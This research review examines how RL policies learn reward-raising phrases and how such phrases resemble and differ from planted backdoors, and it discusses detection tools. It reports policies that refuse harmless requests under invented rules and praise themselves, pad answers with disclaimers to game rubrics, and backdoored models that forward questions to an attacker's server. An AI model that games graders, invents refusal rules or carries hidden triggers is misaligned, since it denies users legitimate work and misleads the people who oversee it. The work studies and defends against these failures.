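*Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) describes an early case. A language model used written principles to judge which of two responses to a hostile prompt was less harmful. The researchers trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these comparisons and 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. Policies trained for too long against this reward model became too harsh, or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies to hostile prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy firmly rejected the idea and then added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

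The researchers rewrote the principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive responses. This seemed to help, though they report only their impression. When the comparing model reasoned step by step, its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 percent, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore kept the probabilities between 40 and 60 percent. On its own, a label of 99 percent trains the reward model to score the two responses 4.6 points apart, because log(0.99/0.01) is 4.6. A label of 60 percent trains it to score them only 0.4 points apart. The limit shrinks every score gap in the harmlessness data, including any gap caused by a stock phrase.

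Anthropic's earlier assistants often answered sensitive questions with a canned "I can't answer that". *Constitutional AI* attributes this to the instructions given to annotators, which were to choose the more harmless of two responses. Few responses are more harmless than an empty refusal, so the reward models probably learned to favour evasion. For the 2022 comparisons, the researchers instead asked annotators to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. By that standard, a policy trained on the older data got worse late in training, and the researchers suspect this was because it was becoming more evasive.

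A refusal can therefore raise or lower reward, depending on what the annotators were trying to reward. In the LMArena data that Movva and colleagues studied, voters penalised refusals heavily, even correct ones. Lambert describes how some chat assistants in 2023 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. He considers it inaccurate to blame the training method for this, and notes that such refusals became less prominent as developers gained more control over their models.

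### "Unfortunately"

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a study of lying, reports a more recent stock opener. Its prompts gave an assistant sensitive information, such as news that the user's personal data had leaked, which it could either disclose or hide. A detector read the model's internal activity and flagged likely lies. The researchers then simulated two labellers choosing between a truthful response and a lie. A cheap labeller picked the lie about 73 percent of the time when the detector had missed it, while a better labeller, who handled the flagged lies, picked the truth about 88 percent of the time. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and then trained policies against it.

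Hollinsworth and colleagues then had GPT-4o read batches of responses and describe any recurring patterns. Policies based on Llama had mild habits, such as opening with "Certainly" or closing with an offer of more information. The smallest policy, Qwen3-0.6B, opened nearly every response with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and later changed direction with "However". Many of these responses were truthful. The researchers suggest that the policy had learned a style that earned high reward whatever the content.

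The paper didn't measure how much opening with "Unfortunately" raises reward, and there are other explanations for the opener. A truthful answer to these prompts often contains bad news, so "Unfortunately" is a natural way to begin. The policy had also learned to imitate the preferred responses before reinforcement learning started, and it could have picked up the opener then. The reward model may also have learned to associate the opener with disclosure, since the truthful response was usually the preferred one when the detector was sensitive. In that case, the opener would raise the reward of a lie as well. Scoring both truthful and deceptive responses with and without the opener would test this.

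### Warnings that a rubric asks for

A disclaimer can earn reward under a rubric even when the judge makes no mistake. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions and checked the results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its errors grew during training. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied. On medical questions, the share of these that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

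Training with the better judge still didn't produce better answers. The panel preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8 percent of medical prompts when it applied the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it judged overall quality without them. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the panel's rating for factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 out of 7.

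According to the study, this happens because the rubrics mostly reward a response for including particular content. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts by what the judge has to check. Criteria that require particular content had 90.2 percent of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content had 8.6 percent. The table shows how often the policy satisfied the main types of criteria before and after training.

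| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Something to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| A topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |

Safety disclaimers improved the most. They supplied about a fifth of the total increase (counting each type's gain multiplied by its weight), despite having less than a tenth of the weight. To meet a typical criterion, the response must tell the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action. A model can do that with one stock sentence after almost any medical question, but it has to know a particular fact about blood plasma in pregnancy to state it.

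The panel's safety rating fell from 5.76 to 5.61 despite the extra warnings, even though the panel was told to treat missing warnings as a fault. Some warnings may have helped, but new factual errors may have cancelled out the benefit. On HealthBench, where disclaimer criteria carry 18.6 percent of the weight, the share of those criteria satisfied rose from 45.4 to 56.2 percent, but the safety rating rose only from 5.11 to 5.14.

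The study presents this analysis as correlational. Satisfying the content criteria correlated with longer answers and more false claims, but the researchers didn't change the weights and retrain to see whether the problem went away. The figures also can't distinguish boilerplate from warnings a patient needed.

### A refusal under an invented rule

The refusals found by Liu and colleagues are better evidence, because the requests were harmless and the researchers read the judge's reasons for accepting one refusal. Small Qwen3 judges supplied the reward. They were trained on about 164,000 responses scored by the larger gpt-oss-120b, which also graded the policies on 1,000 new prompts. Some judges gave a score directly. Others were first trained to imitate the larger model's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning to match its scores.

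Policies trained with the direct judges hacked their reward, but those trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters scored well with the large model too, so they appeared successful from the scores alone. The large model's scores for these policies rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

Liu and colleagues read about 100 responses from a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused the request, made up a rule forbidding exactly what the user had asked for, and praised the refusal. It also added text after the refusal that made the response look finished. The researchers think the late jump in scores came when the policies discovered effective strategies, which fits the way a rare phrase spreads under GRPO.

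The large judge's reasoning about one response suggests why the strategy raised reward. The response refused to write a 350-word essay on habits for success, citing an invented rule. The judge accepted the rule as real and concluded that it forbade the essay, so the refusal was correct. It found no adversarial content and gave the top mark of 9. A plain refusal would have offered no such justification. This is only one example, and the study didn't score the refusal, the rule and the self-praise separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

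Warning the judge about this strategy didn't help. The original instructions already required it to check whether a response was designed to get a high score and, if so, to treat it as very poor. They also marked where the response began and ended. The researchers changed the format, content and structure of these instructions to target the strategy, and added rules to the system message, which the judge was trained to prioritize. They made several attempts, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect the strategy.

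Stricter instructions had worked much better in *OPD Before RL*, where they cut a self-praising policy's score by about half. The tasks may explain the difference, since the judge in that study had to notice that a derivation was missing, while here it had to question a rule that plausibly excused the missing essay.

### Why the strategy carried over to the larger judge

The policy never trained against gpt-oss-120b, yet its strategy worked on that model. How the small judge was trained seems to matter. The researchers also trained judges with reinforcement learning alone, without copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. On fixed responses, the 4-billion-parameter version agreed with gpt-oss-120b nearly as well as the judge that had copied its reasoning, scoring 85.1 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect. But policies trained with these judges got high scores only from the judge used in training.

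Policies trained with judges that reasoned less also did worse, on average, when the large model graded them. Two such judges wrote about 43 and 200 tokens before each mark, while a judge that had learned from long reasoning wrote an average of 982. Giving a direct judge a rubric written by the large model didn't prevent ordinary reward hacking either.

Liu and colleagues conclude that policies trained with reasoning judges satisfy the standard judge better, but can also become adversarial. Both findings may arise because a small judge that copies a large one's reasoning also copies its blind spots, so a strategy that works on the small judge is more likely to work on the large one.

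### High scores on a public benchmark

The researchers then tested the policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark with different prompts and a different judge. The judge, GPT-4.1, compares each response with one from a baseline model. The policy beat the baseline about 90 percent of the time in creative writing. The table also includes a second policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time.

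| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B policy, pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B policy, single-response judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 47.9% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, but most are far larger and stronger than Llama 3.1 8B. The first policy did much worse on the hard prompts, which include software engineering and mathematics, perhaps because a refusal is less likely to beat a response with working code.

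The second policy instead added requirements that the user hadn't stated but its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own and mark the other response down for missing them. Adding requirements is another false claim of authority, since the policy was in effect speaking for the user. The policy also praised itself repeatedly. Its strategy worked on hard prompts as well as creative ones. The scores above include the benchmark's correction for style; without it, the second policy scored 99.2 percent in creative writing and 97.2 percent on hard prompts.

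These results show that a learned strategy can transfer to a judge with a different task and different instructions, but not that it transfers to any judge. OpenAI developed both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so the two may share weaknesses. The policies based on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 didn't reach the same level, which the researchers attribute to differences in the starting models.

A reward can include a separate check for refusals. On harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages a reward model's score with a score from a GPT-5-mini judge that looks for refusals. The judge's instructions include a severity scale from 1 to 5, with a plain refusal at 3 and one that cites a policy at 4, so inventing a rule would make a refusal worse. The approach depends on knowing in advance which prompts are harmless, while an invented rule implies that the prompt is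 harmful.

### "I am a woman"

The most direct evidence on claims of identity comes from reward models. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) tested short statements such as "I am a woman." and "I am white." The abstract calls these query prefixes, but the researchers placed them at the start of the response, where a policy could write them. The reward model compared two copies of the same response that differed only in the prefix.

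One reward model, built on Llama 2 7B, was trained on comments from a Reddit legal advice forum, where votes showed which comments people preferred. The table shows how often it scored the first version higher than the second.

| First version | Second version | First version chosen |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | no prefix | 98.8% |
| "I am a man." | no prefix | 93.0% |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 90.5% |
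| "I am black." | no prefix | 99.4% |
| "I am white." | no prefix | 90.6% |
| "I am black." | "I am white." | 79.4% |

The two versions differ only in the prefix, so even a tiny increase in reward can produce percentages like these. A second test shows that the effect was large enough to change the model's choice between two different comments. Without prefixes, the model picked the better comment 79 percent of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to the worse comment reduced the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points, and adding it to the better comment raised it by 9.

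Every prefix raised the reward, so part of the increase may come from adding any personal statement. The researchers didn't test this with a neutral sentence of the same length. Comparing "I am a woman." with "I am a man." avoids this problem, and the identity itself made a difference there.

The bias seems to come mostly from the preference data. The underlying language models preferred different prefixes before reward training, but converged on similar preferences after training on Reddit data. Reward models trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, in which a machine wrote the responses, generally preferred no prefix. Kumar and colleagues suggest that human-sounding statements look unnatural in that setting. If so, a policy would gain reward by claiming to be a person only if its reward model was trained on text written by people.

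The researchers reduced the bias by adding three copies of each training pair, with randomly chosen prefixes and the same preference. The retrained models favoured responses without a prefix, and prefixes affected their accuracy much less. Training with statements about race also reduced some of the effect of statements about gender. The tests used older models, the newest from the Llama 2 family, and did not involve training a policy.

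### Claims that an expert approved

Several studies have tested whether LLM judges defer to authority. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) used invented book references. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues added more direct claims to wrong solutions to mathematics problems, such as that a mathematics expert had thoroughly validated the response. The judges were supposed to score correctness from 0 to 5.

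Across four judges and six benchmarks, the claim raised the average score in 18 of 24 cases. The mean increase in those 18 was 2.49 percent, or about 0.09 points on a score of 3.6, which overstates the typical effect because it leaves out the cases where the claim failed. The effect varied between judges. On the MATH benchmark, the average score from GPT-3.5 rose from 4.20 to 4.45, while the average from Qwen2.5-72B rose only from 3.48 to 3.50. Other appeals worked at least as often. Telling the judge that it had approved of similar reasoning before raised the score in 22 cases, by an average of 3.55 percent. Warning the judges about persuasion only partly reduced its effect.

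One of the study's seven techniques, called "identity", flatters the judge as a model that values logic. It makes no claim about who wrote the response, so its 20 successes out of 24 are not evidence that a policy would gain by calling itself an expert.

Research on models that answer questions has mixed results on whether a source's rank matters. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), endorsements had more influence when the endorser claimed more expertise. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) found that citations, real or invented, made models hallucinate more, but that the prestige of the venue had a negligible effect. Neither result shows how a judge would grade a response that claims to come from a cardiologist.

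### No known case of a learned identity claim

A limited search of research papers found no training run in which a policy learned to raise its reward by claiming an identity. The closest cases are the two policies trained by Liu and colleagues, which claimed the authority of a platform's rules or of the user. Neither is known to have claimed to be a doctor, a woman or an expert.

A bias in the scorer is not enough to produce such a claim, because the policy must also write it often enough to be rewarded. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

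$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of responses per training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that contain a pattern, and FPR is the judge's false positive rate for that pattern. The result is the expected number of times per step that the judge rewards the pattern at the start of training.

The researchers studied 14 patterns that replace an answer, such as empty symbols and reasoning openers, by adding them to a small policy's fine-tuning data at different rates. They then trained the policy with GRPO against seven judges. Of their 36 main runs, 12 ended in exploitation. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, but that pattern had the highest false positive rate in only 6. The policy did not learn to exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92 within the 300 steps of a run.

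Without the added examples, only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy contained any of the patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03. The three control runs without added examples showed no exploitation.

Claims of identity may be just as rare. Suppose a policy calls itself a mathematician once in 5,000 responses, and each training step has 256 responses. Even if the judge rewarded every such claim, the exposure would be about 0.05 rewarded claims per step. This is a rough guide, because an identity claim usually accompanies an answer, and the policy then gains only the reward that the claim adds to the answer's.

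The same reasoning may explain why the documented cases involve refusals and disclaimers. Developers train chat assistants to refuse some requests and give warnings, so a policy already produces both before reinforcement learning begins, and training has many examples of them to reinforce. Chat assistants are much less likely to call themselves cardiologists. That could change if developers fine-tuned a policy on forum posts, where people often explain who they are, and then used a reward model trained on the same kind of text.

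## How do these phrases resemble backdoors?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that a particular input, called the trigger, switches on. Attackers usually plant one by adding altered examples to the model's training data. A reward-raising phrase resembles a trigger because both are short patterns that change a model's output almost regardless of the rest of the text. With these phrases, though, the flaw is in the reward model, nobody planted it, and the language model being trained supplies the trigger by writing the phrase.

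| | Reward-raising phrase | Backdoor planted in a reward model | Backdoor planted in a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model | Learned reward | Learned reward | Policy |
| Source of the flaw | Ordinary training data | Data altered by an attacker | Data altered by an attacker |
| Place of the trigger | Response | Prompt or response | Usually the prompt |
| Who supplies the trigger | Policy | Attacker, or a policy that writes it | Attacker |
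| What changes | The score rises | The score rises, or the preference flips | The policy's response, for example from a refusal to harmful advice |

These phrases most resemble a backdoor when its planted trigger belongs in the response, where a policy could write it. A planted trigger can push a poor answer's score close to the maximum, while many natural phrases add only a little. The natural phrases most like a planted trigger are the openers that many judges accept in place of an answer.

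### Planted flaws in learned rewards

Three studies planted such flaws on purpose. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who rewards harmful responses whenever a secret word appears. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) altered preference data to favour responses that praised or criticised a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered the data used to train LLM judges.

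| Study | Place of the trigger | Data poisoned | Effect on the reward | Did it reach the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompt | 0.5% | Picks the harmless response in 42.5% of pairs, down from 73.3% | Only at about 5% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Response | 1% or 4.6% | Prefers the planted response in 90% or 88% of pairs, up from 65% or 22% | In 18 of 24 cases |
| Tong and colleagues | Response | 1% | Average score of 4.6 out of 5, up from 1.4 | Not tested |

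The reward model in the first study kept its accuracy of about 74 percent on prompts without the secret word, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the flaw. But passing the flaw on to the policy took about ten times as much poisoned data as creating it in the reward model. The policy learns the flaw only if some of its training prompts contain the secret word and it sometimes answers them with a harmful response that the reward model can reinforce. More poisoned data supplies more of these prompts and strengthens the reward model's preference for harmful responses. Poisoning 3 percent of the data was enough when the researchers ran reinforcement learning for two passes over the data instead of one, or limited the poisoned prompts to one topic. They also trained the reward model and the policy on the same prompts, and with new prompts the secret word might never have appeared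 in the policy's training.

The trigger in *Best-of-Venom* is more like a reward-raising phrase, because the policy writes it. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote 32 responses to every prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the one the reward model scored highest. When the planted preference was for praise, ten of the twelve policies ended up praising the chosen company or group in at least 95 percent of their responses, even when the prompt had nothing to do with that target. Policies rarely learned to criticise a target as reliably. Baumgärtner and colleagues compare the attack to reward hacking, except that an attacker deliberately added the shortcut.

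The flawed reward was only part of the cause, because the researchers had also put the planted responses into the examples that the policy imitated before reinforcement learning. The policy was therefore already mentioning the company or group when reinforcement learning began. The attack succeeded in every case where more than 5.3 percent of the policy's responses at that point mentioned the company or group in the intended tone. The researchers conclude that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only for things the policy already says about that often. The threshold comes from 24 cases and three rounds of training, so longer training might reinforce rarer statements.

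One of the two reward models preferred the planted responses to the original human ones in 65 percent of pairs when trained on unaltered Reddit data, and in 90 percent when trained on poisoned data. A language model had written the planted responses, which may explain the preference on unaltered data.

### A judge that learned from honest marks

Tong and colleagues trained their policy separately to write the trigger in every response, so their study shows how a backdoored judge reacts to the trigger but not whether a policy would discover it through reinforcement learning. With 10 percent of the data poisoned, the judge's average score rose from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5, while GPT-4o-mini gave the same policy an average of 1.6. Triggers in the question or the rubric also worked, with average scores of 3.8 and 4.4.

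The mildest version of the attack is the most informative about natural phrases. The attacker falsified no scores and put the trigger in training responses that had earned the top score. A rare word still raised the judge's average score from 1.3 to 2.3, though triggers based on style or sentence structure gave no increase. The judge had learned to reward the word because it accompanied good answers. A reward model can learn to favour "Great question!" for the same reason from unaltered data, where nobody arranged the association.

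Backdoors don't require a learned reward. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) studied training in which a fixed rule supplies the reward, and found that a small amount of poisoned data was enough to plant a trigger that bypasses a policy's safety training. The study therefore belongs in the last column of the first table, where the flaw is in the policy itself.

### Reinforcement learning as a search for triggers

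If a learned reward has a trigger, reinforcement learning can find it, but only if the policy sometimes writes it. Suppose a training run produces 500,000 responses. An opener that the policy uses once in a thousand responses will appear about 500 times. A string with a one-in-a-billion chance per response has only a 0.05 percent chance of appearing at all, however much reward it would earn.

This suggests that training will usually expose a natural phrase and miss a rare planted string. The strongest trigger in *BadJudge* was the nonsense word "cf", which an ordinary policy would hardly ever write at the start of an answer. Training can't expose a trigger in the prompt, because the policy doesn't write the prompts.

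Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, tested how rare a rewarded behaviour can be and still spread. They used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to forward questions to an attacker's server. The server returned correct answers, so forwarding a question earned more reward than the model's own attempt. Because the reward was accurate and the reinforcement learning data were clean, the experiment tests whether reinforcement learning can find and amplify a rare behaviour even when the reward has no flaw.

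Before reinforcement learning, both models forwarded at most 0.2 percent of questions. Qwen3-8B forwarded none for the first 144 training steps, then nearly all of them by step 300. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate began to climb around step 40 and reached about 98 percent. On questions unlike those in training, the rates were about 20 percent for Qwen3-8B and about 13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the researchers started from a version of Qwen3-8B trained on fewer poisoned examples, 600 steps of the same reinforcement learning did not amplify the behaviour.

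The first Qwen run also shows that a very rare behaviour can become common. If the run used the batch size the study lists for this model, 64 responses per step, the policy wrote more than 9,000 responses before it forwarded a question. Lyu and colleagues measured how often a judge rewards a pattern at the start of training, and saw no exploitation below 1.92 rewarded uses per step. The Qwen run started far below that, so their figure can't be a general minimum. Ordinary training may have made forwarding more likely before it first appeared.

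A further experiment by Lai and colleagues shows that a phrase can spread even if it does not raise the reward. The server added a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer to its correct answers, and Qwen3-8B copied it into its responses. On 103 separate questions about printers, mentions of the brand rose from 7 to 68 percent, and the model no longer needed the server to produce them. The reward did not favour the brand, but training reinforced the recommendation because it appeared with correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the recommendation, so training could not reinforce it.

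The training prompts also limit the search. In another version, the poisoned data taught the models to forward a question only if it contained a certain instruction about multiple-choice answers. After training, Claude Haiku 4.5 forwarded about 73 percent of questions with the instruction and 7 percent of those without it. This worked because the instruction is common in training prompts. If it had been rare, reinforcement learning would have had few chances to strengthen the behaviour.

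### Finding a planted trigger

Security researchers also search for triggers directly. *BEAGLE* (2023) describes a method for image classifiers called trigger inversion, which looks for one small change that makes the model put many different images in the same class. If an unusually small change is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. The method is unreliable when the defender doesn't know what form the trigger takes.

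Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) tried this on language models in a contest described in *Competition Report*. They planted a different trigger in each of five chat models by poisoning 25 percent of the data, and asked teams to find strings that made the models' responses as harmful as possible. A separate, unpoisoned reward model scored the responses, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The total score across the five models was 12.0 without a trigger, −37.7 with the planted triggers and −33.4 with the winning team's strings. The runner-up recovered one planted trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly.

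All five models came from the same base model, so the two best teams could compare them and look for tokens whose internal representations had changed unusually in just one. A developer would rarely have such a set of near-identical models, and the search would be much harder without one.

For one model, the winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger and produced more harmful responses, scoring −7.1 against the trigger's −5.2. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor. These results weaken the case that a rare planted string will stay hidden during training, because a policy might come across a more common substitute. Both results concern backdoored policies, though, and a backdoored reward model may respond to fewer substitutes. An attacker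 can also design a backdoor that needs a secret key. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) contrasts such backdoors with natural weaknesses, which anyone can exploit. A training run without reward hacking is therefore weak evidence that the reward has no backdoor.

### Would the same tools find natural phrases?

Trigger inversion has a simple equivalent for a reward model. The target is the string $t$ with the highest average uplift:

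$$t^{*} = \arg\max_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[r(x,\ t + y) - r(x,\ y)\big]$$

Trigger inversion is easier to set up on a reward model, which outputs a single number, than on a model that writes text. Tong and colleagues consider it unsuitable for judges that write out feedback, because there are too many possible outputs. The search could still target a judge's final mark, although gradients through the written feedback would be hard to use.

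Searches of this kind have found natural triggers, which nobody planted, in other scoring models. In *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021), a study of automatic essay graders, strings of three tokens raised the scores of 43 to 100 percent of essays, depending on the essay question. The survey *Explainable Information Retrieval* (2022) describes a string, "hinduism earthquakes childbirth tornadoes Wikipedia", that moved documents up by 63 places on average in a search engine's ranking model.

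But a policy would almost never write that string. A search that looks only for the highest uplift can return text that poses no threat in training and miss a common opener with a smaller uplift. *AdvJudge-Zero* dealt with this by searching only strings that a language model is likely to produce. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored every single token as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, so it needed no guided search. Most reward-raising phrases are too long to find by scoring every possibility.

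Longer triggers are harder to recover, even when researchers know what to look for. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compared methods for recovering triggers from language models that classify text. Several could recover the one-token trigger "mb" in some settings, but the gap between the best method and the others was especially large for "Tell me seriously," which is about as long as an opener of three or four words. A self-assessment may be harder still to recover, because "this is correct" and "all requirements are met" share a meaning but almost no words. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to use a model's internal activity to reconstruct triggers defined by their meaning, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

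Some tools train a model to search for triggers. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write triggers that fool a poisoned classifier. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses it to train a backdoored model to propose its own trigger. If a reward model replaced the classifier in *BadLLM-TG*, the method would be close to ordinary policy training, except that the model's only task would be to find the trigger. Developers could therefore use it to look for exploits before the real training run, though the model would still have to start with strings that it sometimes writes.

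Other scanners rely on traces of the attack. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) makes a suspect model produce memorised poisoned examples, then looks for unusual outputs and attention patterns. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. A natural phrase has no poisoned examples to reproduce, and a reward model that outputs only a number can't reproduce its training data. Even when a trigger was planted, sampling from the model may not reveal it. When *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter obsession, only one was related to it.

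A suspected trigger or phrase is easy to check once someone has identified it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) inserts a known trigger into the prompt, leaves both responses unchanged, and tests whether the reward model's preference flips. Measuring how much a phrase raises the reward is nearly the same test, except that the phrase is added to the response.

### Natural backdoors in classifiers

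Ordinary classifiers can contain backdoors that nobody planted. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 models downloaded from the internet and found at least one such backdoor in each, 315 in total. In a model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, adding the word "tomatoes" changed its classification of 90 percent of test reviews.

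Tao and colleagues' definition of a backdoor fits reward-raising phrases well. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, and a single trigger must cause errors on most inputs without changing how a person would classify them. For a learned reward, the last condition means the phrase leaves the answer's quality unchanged. Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, which also explains much of why reward models score certain wording higher.

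Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315. This is the best available evidence that security tools would miss many reward-raising phrases, though most of the models classified images and none was a reward model. The scanners were built to find planted backdoors, which may partly explain why they missed so many. *EX-RAY* (2021) treats natural features that act as triggers as a source of confusion, and tries to separate them from planted ones. Someone checking a reward model would want to keep the natural triggers in the results, because a policy can exploit them just as well.

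*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that no method can separate planted patterns from natural ones without assumptions about the data or the attack. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary image classifier label the whole picture "tennis ball", just as a planted sticker might. The training data alone don't reveal whether an attacker put such a pattern there.

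One defence against backdoors assumes that the planted trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the model, and removes the training examples that contain it. This is risky for preference data, where the strongest feature may be a correct answer or a clear explanation, and removing those examples would damage the reward model. A developer would first need to judge whether the feature makes responses better, just as they would to tell a phrase that only raises the reward from a useful sentence.

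## How can such phrases be detected?

The simplest tests count phrases in responses a policy generated during training. Someone who can also query the reward can measure how much a phrase changes it. Another grader or the reward model's internal activity can reveal reward hacking even before anyone knows which phrase to look for.

### Counting phrases in training outputs

Take a phrase and two samples of responses, one from early in training and one from late, to the same prompts. If $p_{\text{early}}$ and $p_{\text{late}}$ are the shares of responses that contain the phrase, the usual test statistic is

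$$z = \frac{p_{\text{late}} - p_{\text{early}}}{\sqrt{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{early}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{late}}}\right)}}$$

where $n$ is the size of each sample and $\bar{p}$ is the share in both samples together. For independent responses, chance alone seldom produces a $z$ above 2. Responses to the same prompt resemble each other, so a cautious developer would look for a much larger value.

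A rise shows that the policy changed, but not that the reward caused it. The next step is to compare scores within each prompt:

$$D = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \big(\bar{r}_j^{\text{ with}} - \bar{r}_j^{\text{ without}}\big)$$

For each prompt $j$, this subtracts the average score of the responses without the phrase from the average score of those with it, so easy and hard prompts don't distort the result. OpenAI used this kind of within-task comparison to trace its models' habit of mentioning goblins. The comparison uses only the $M$ prompts that received both kinds of response. Once the policy uses the phrase every time, no such prompts remain, and the developer has to go back to earlier training steps.

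If nobody has a phrase in mind, a program can count every short sequence of words and rank the sequences by how much their frequency increased. Among 100,000 sequences with no real change, about 1,000 would pass a significance test at the 1 percent level by chance, so the top candidates need checking on a fresh batch of responses.

### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues automated this kind of search with a language model agent, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA). It received the prompts, responses, rubrics and scores from the CHERRL training runs, but not the clean scores or the planted bonuses. It could sample responses from any step, write and run Python programs, and keep a list of hypotheses. It then either named the training step where reward hacking began and gave its evidence, or raised no alarm.

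The researchers tested the detector on the six runs that ended in reward hacking. They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with two fixed monitors that judged each step alone. Each method's error is the number of training steps between the onset it reported and the reference onset, added up over the runs.

| Detector | Total error | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 |
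| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 420 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 217, over three runs | 3 |
| Fixed monitor that also saw scores | 300, over three runs | 3 |

The best version's total error of 120 steps makes it look less accurate than it was, because 82 of those steps come from the structural feature on VerInstruct. That feature spread so gradually that different thresholds put its onset anywhere from step 301 to step 443, and the agent chose step 383. Claude Code, using the same underlying model, had a larger total error, so RHDA's tools and procedure probably helped.

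Both fixed monitors missed all three HealthBench runs. A closing like "feel free to ask" is easy to miss because it looks harmless in any one response and becomes suspicious only when its frequency climbs. But the monitors also read only three responses at each of 16 steps, using about 0.1 million tokens per run, against 1.7 million for the best agent. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the agent's advantage came from comparing steps. Even with the higher token use, the agent cost only about five cents per run.

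In the successful searches the researchers examined, the agent sampled the whole run, picked a candidate phrase, found the stretch where it became common, and read that stretch closely. An exploratory version with a different model mostly compared the first and last steps. It put the onset in one run at step 631, but the reference onset was step 116. Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting an onset show a period when the phrase was rare, its rise, and later steps where it persists and still earns reward.

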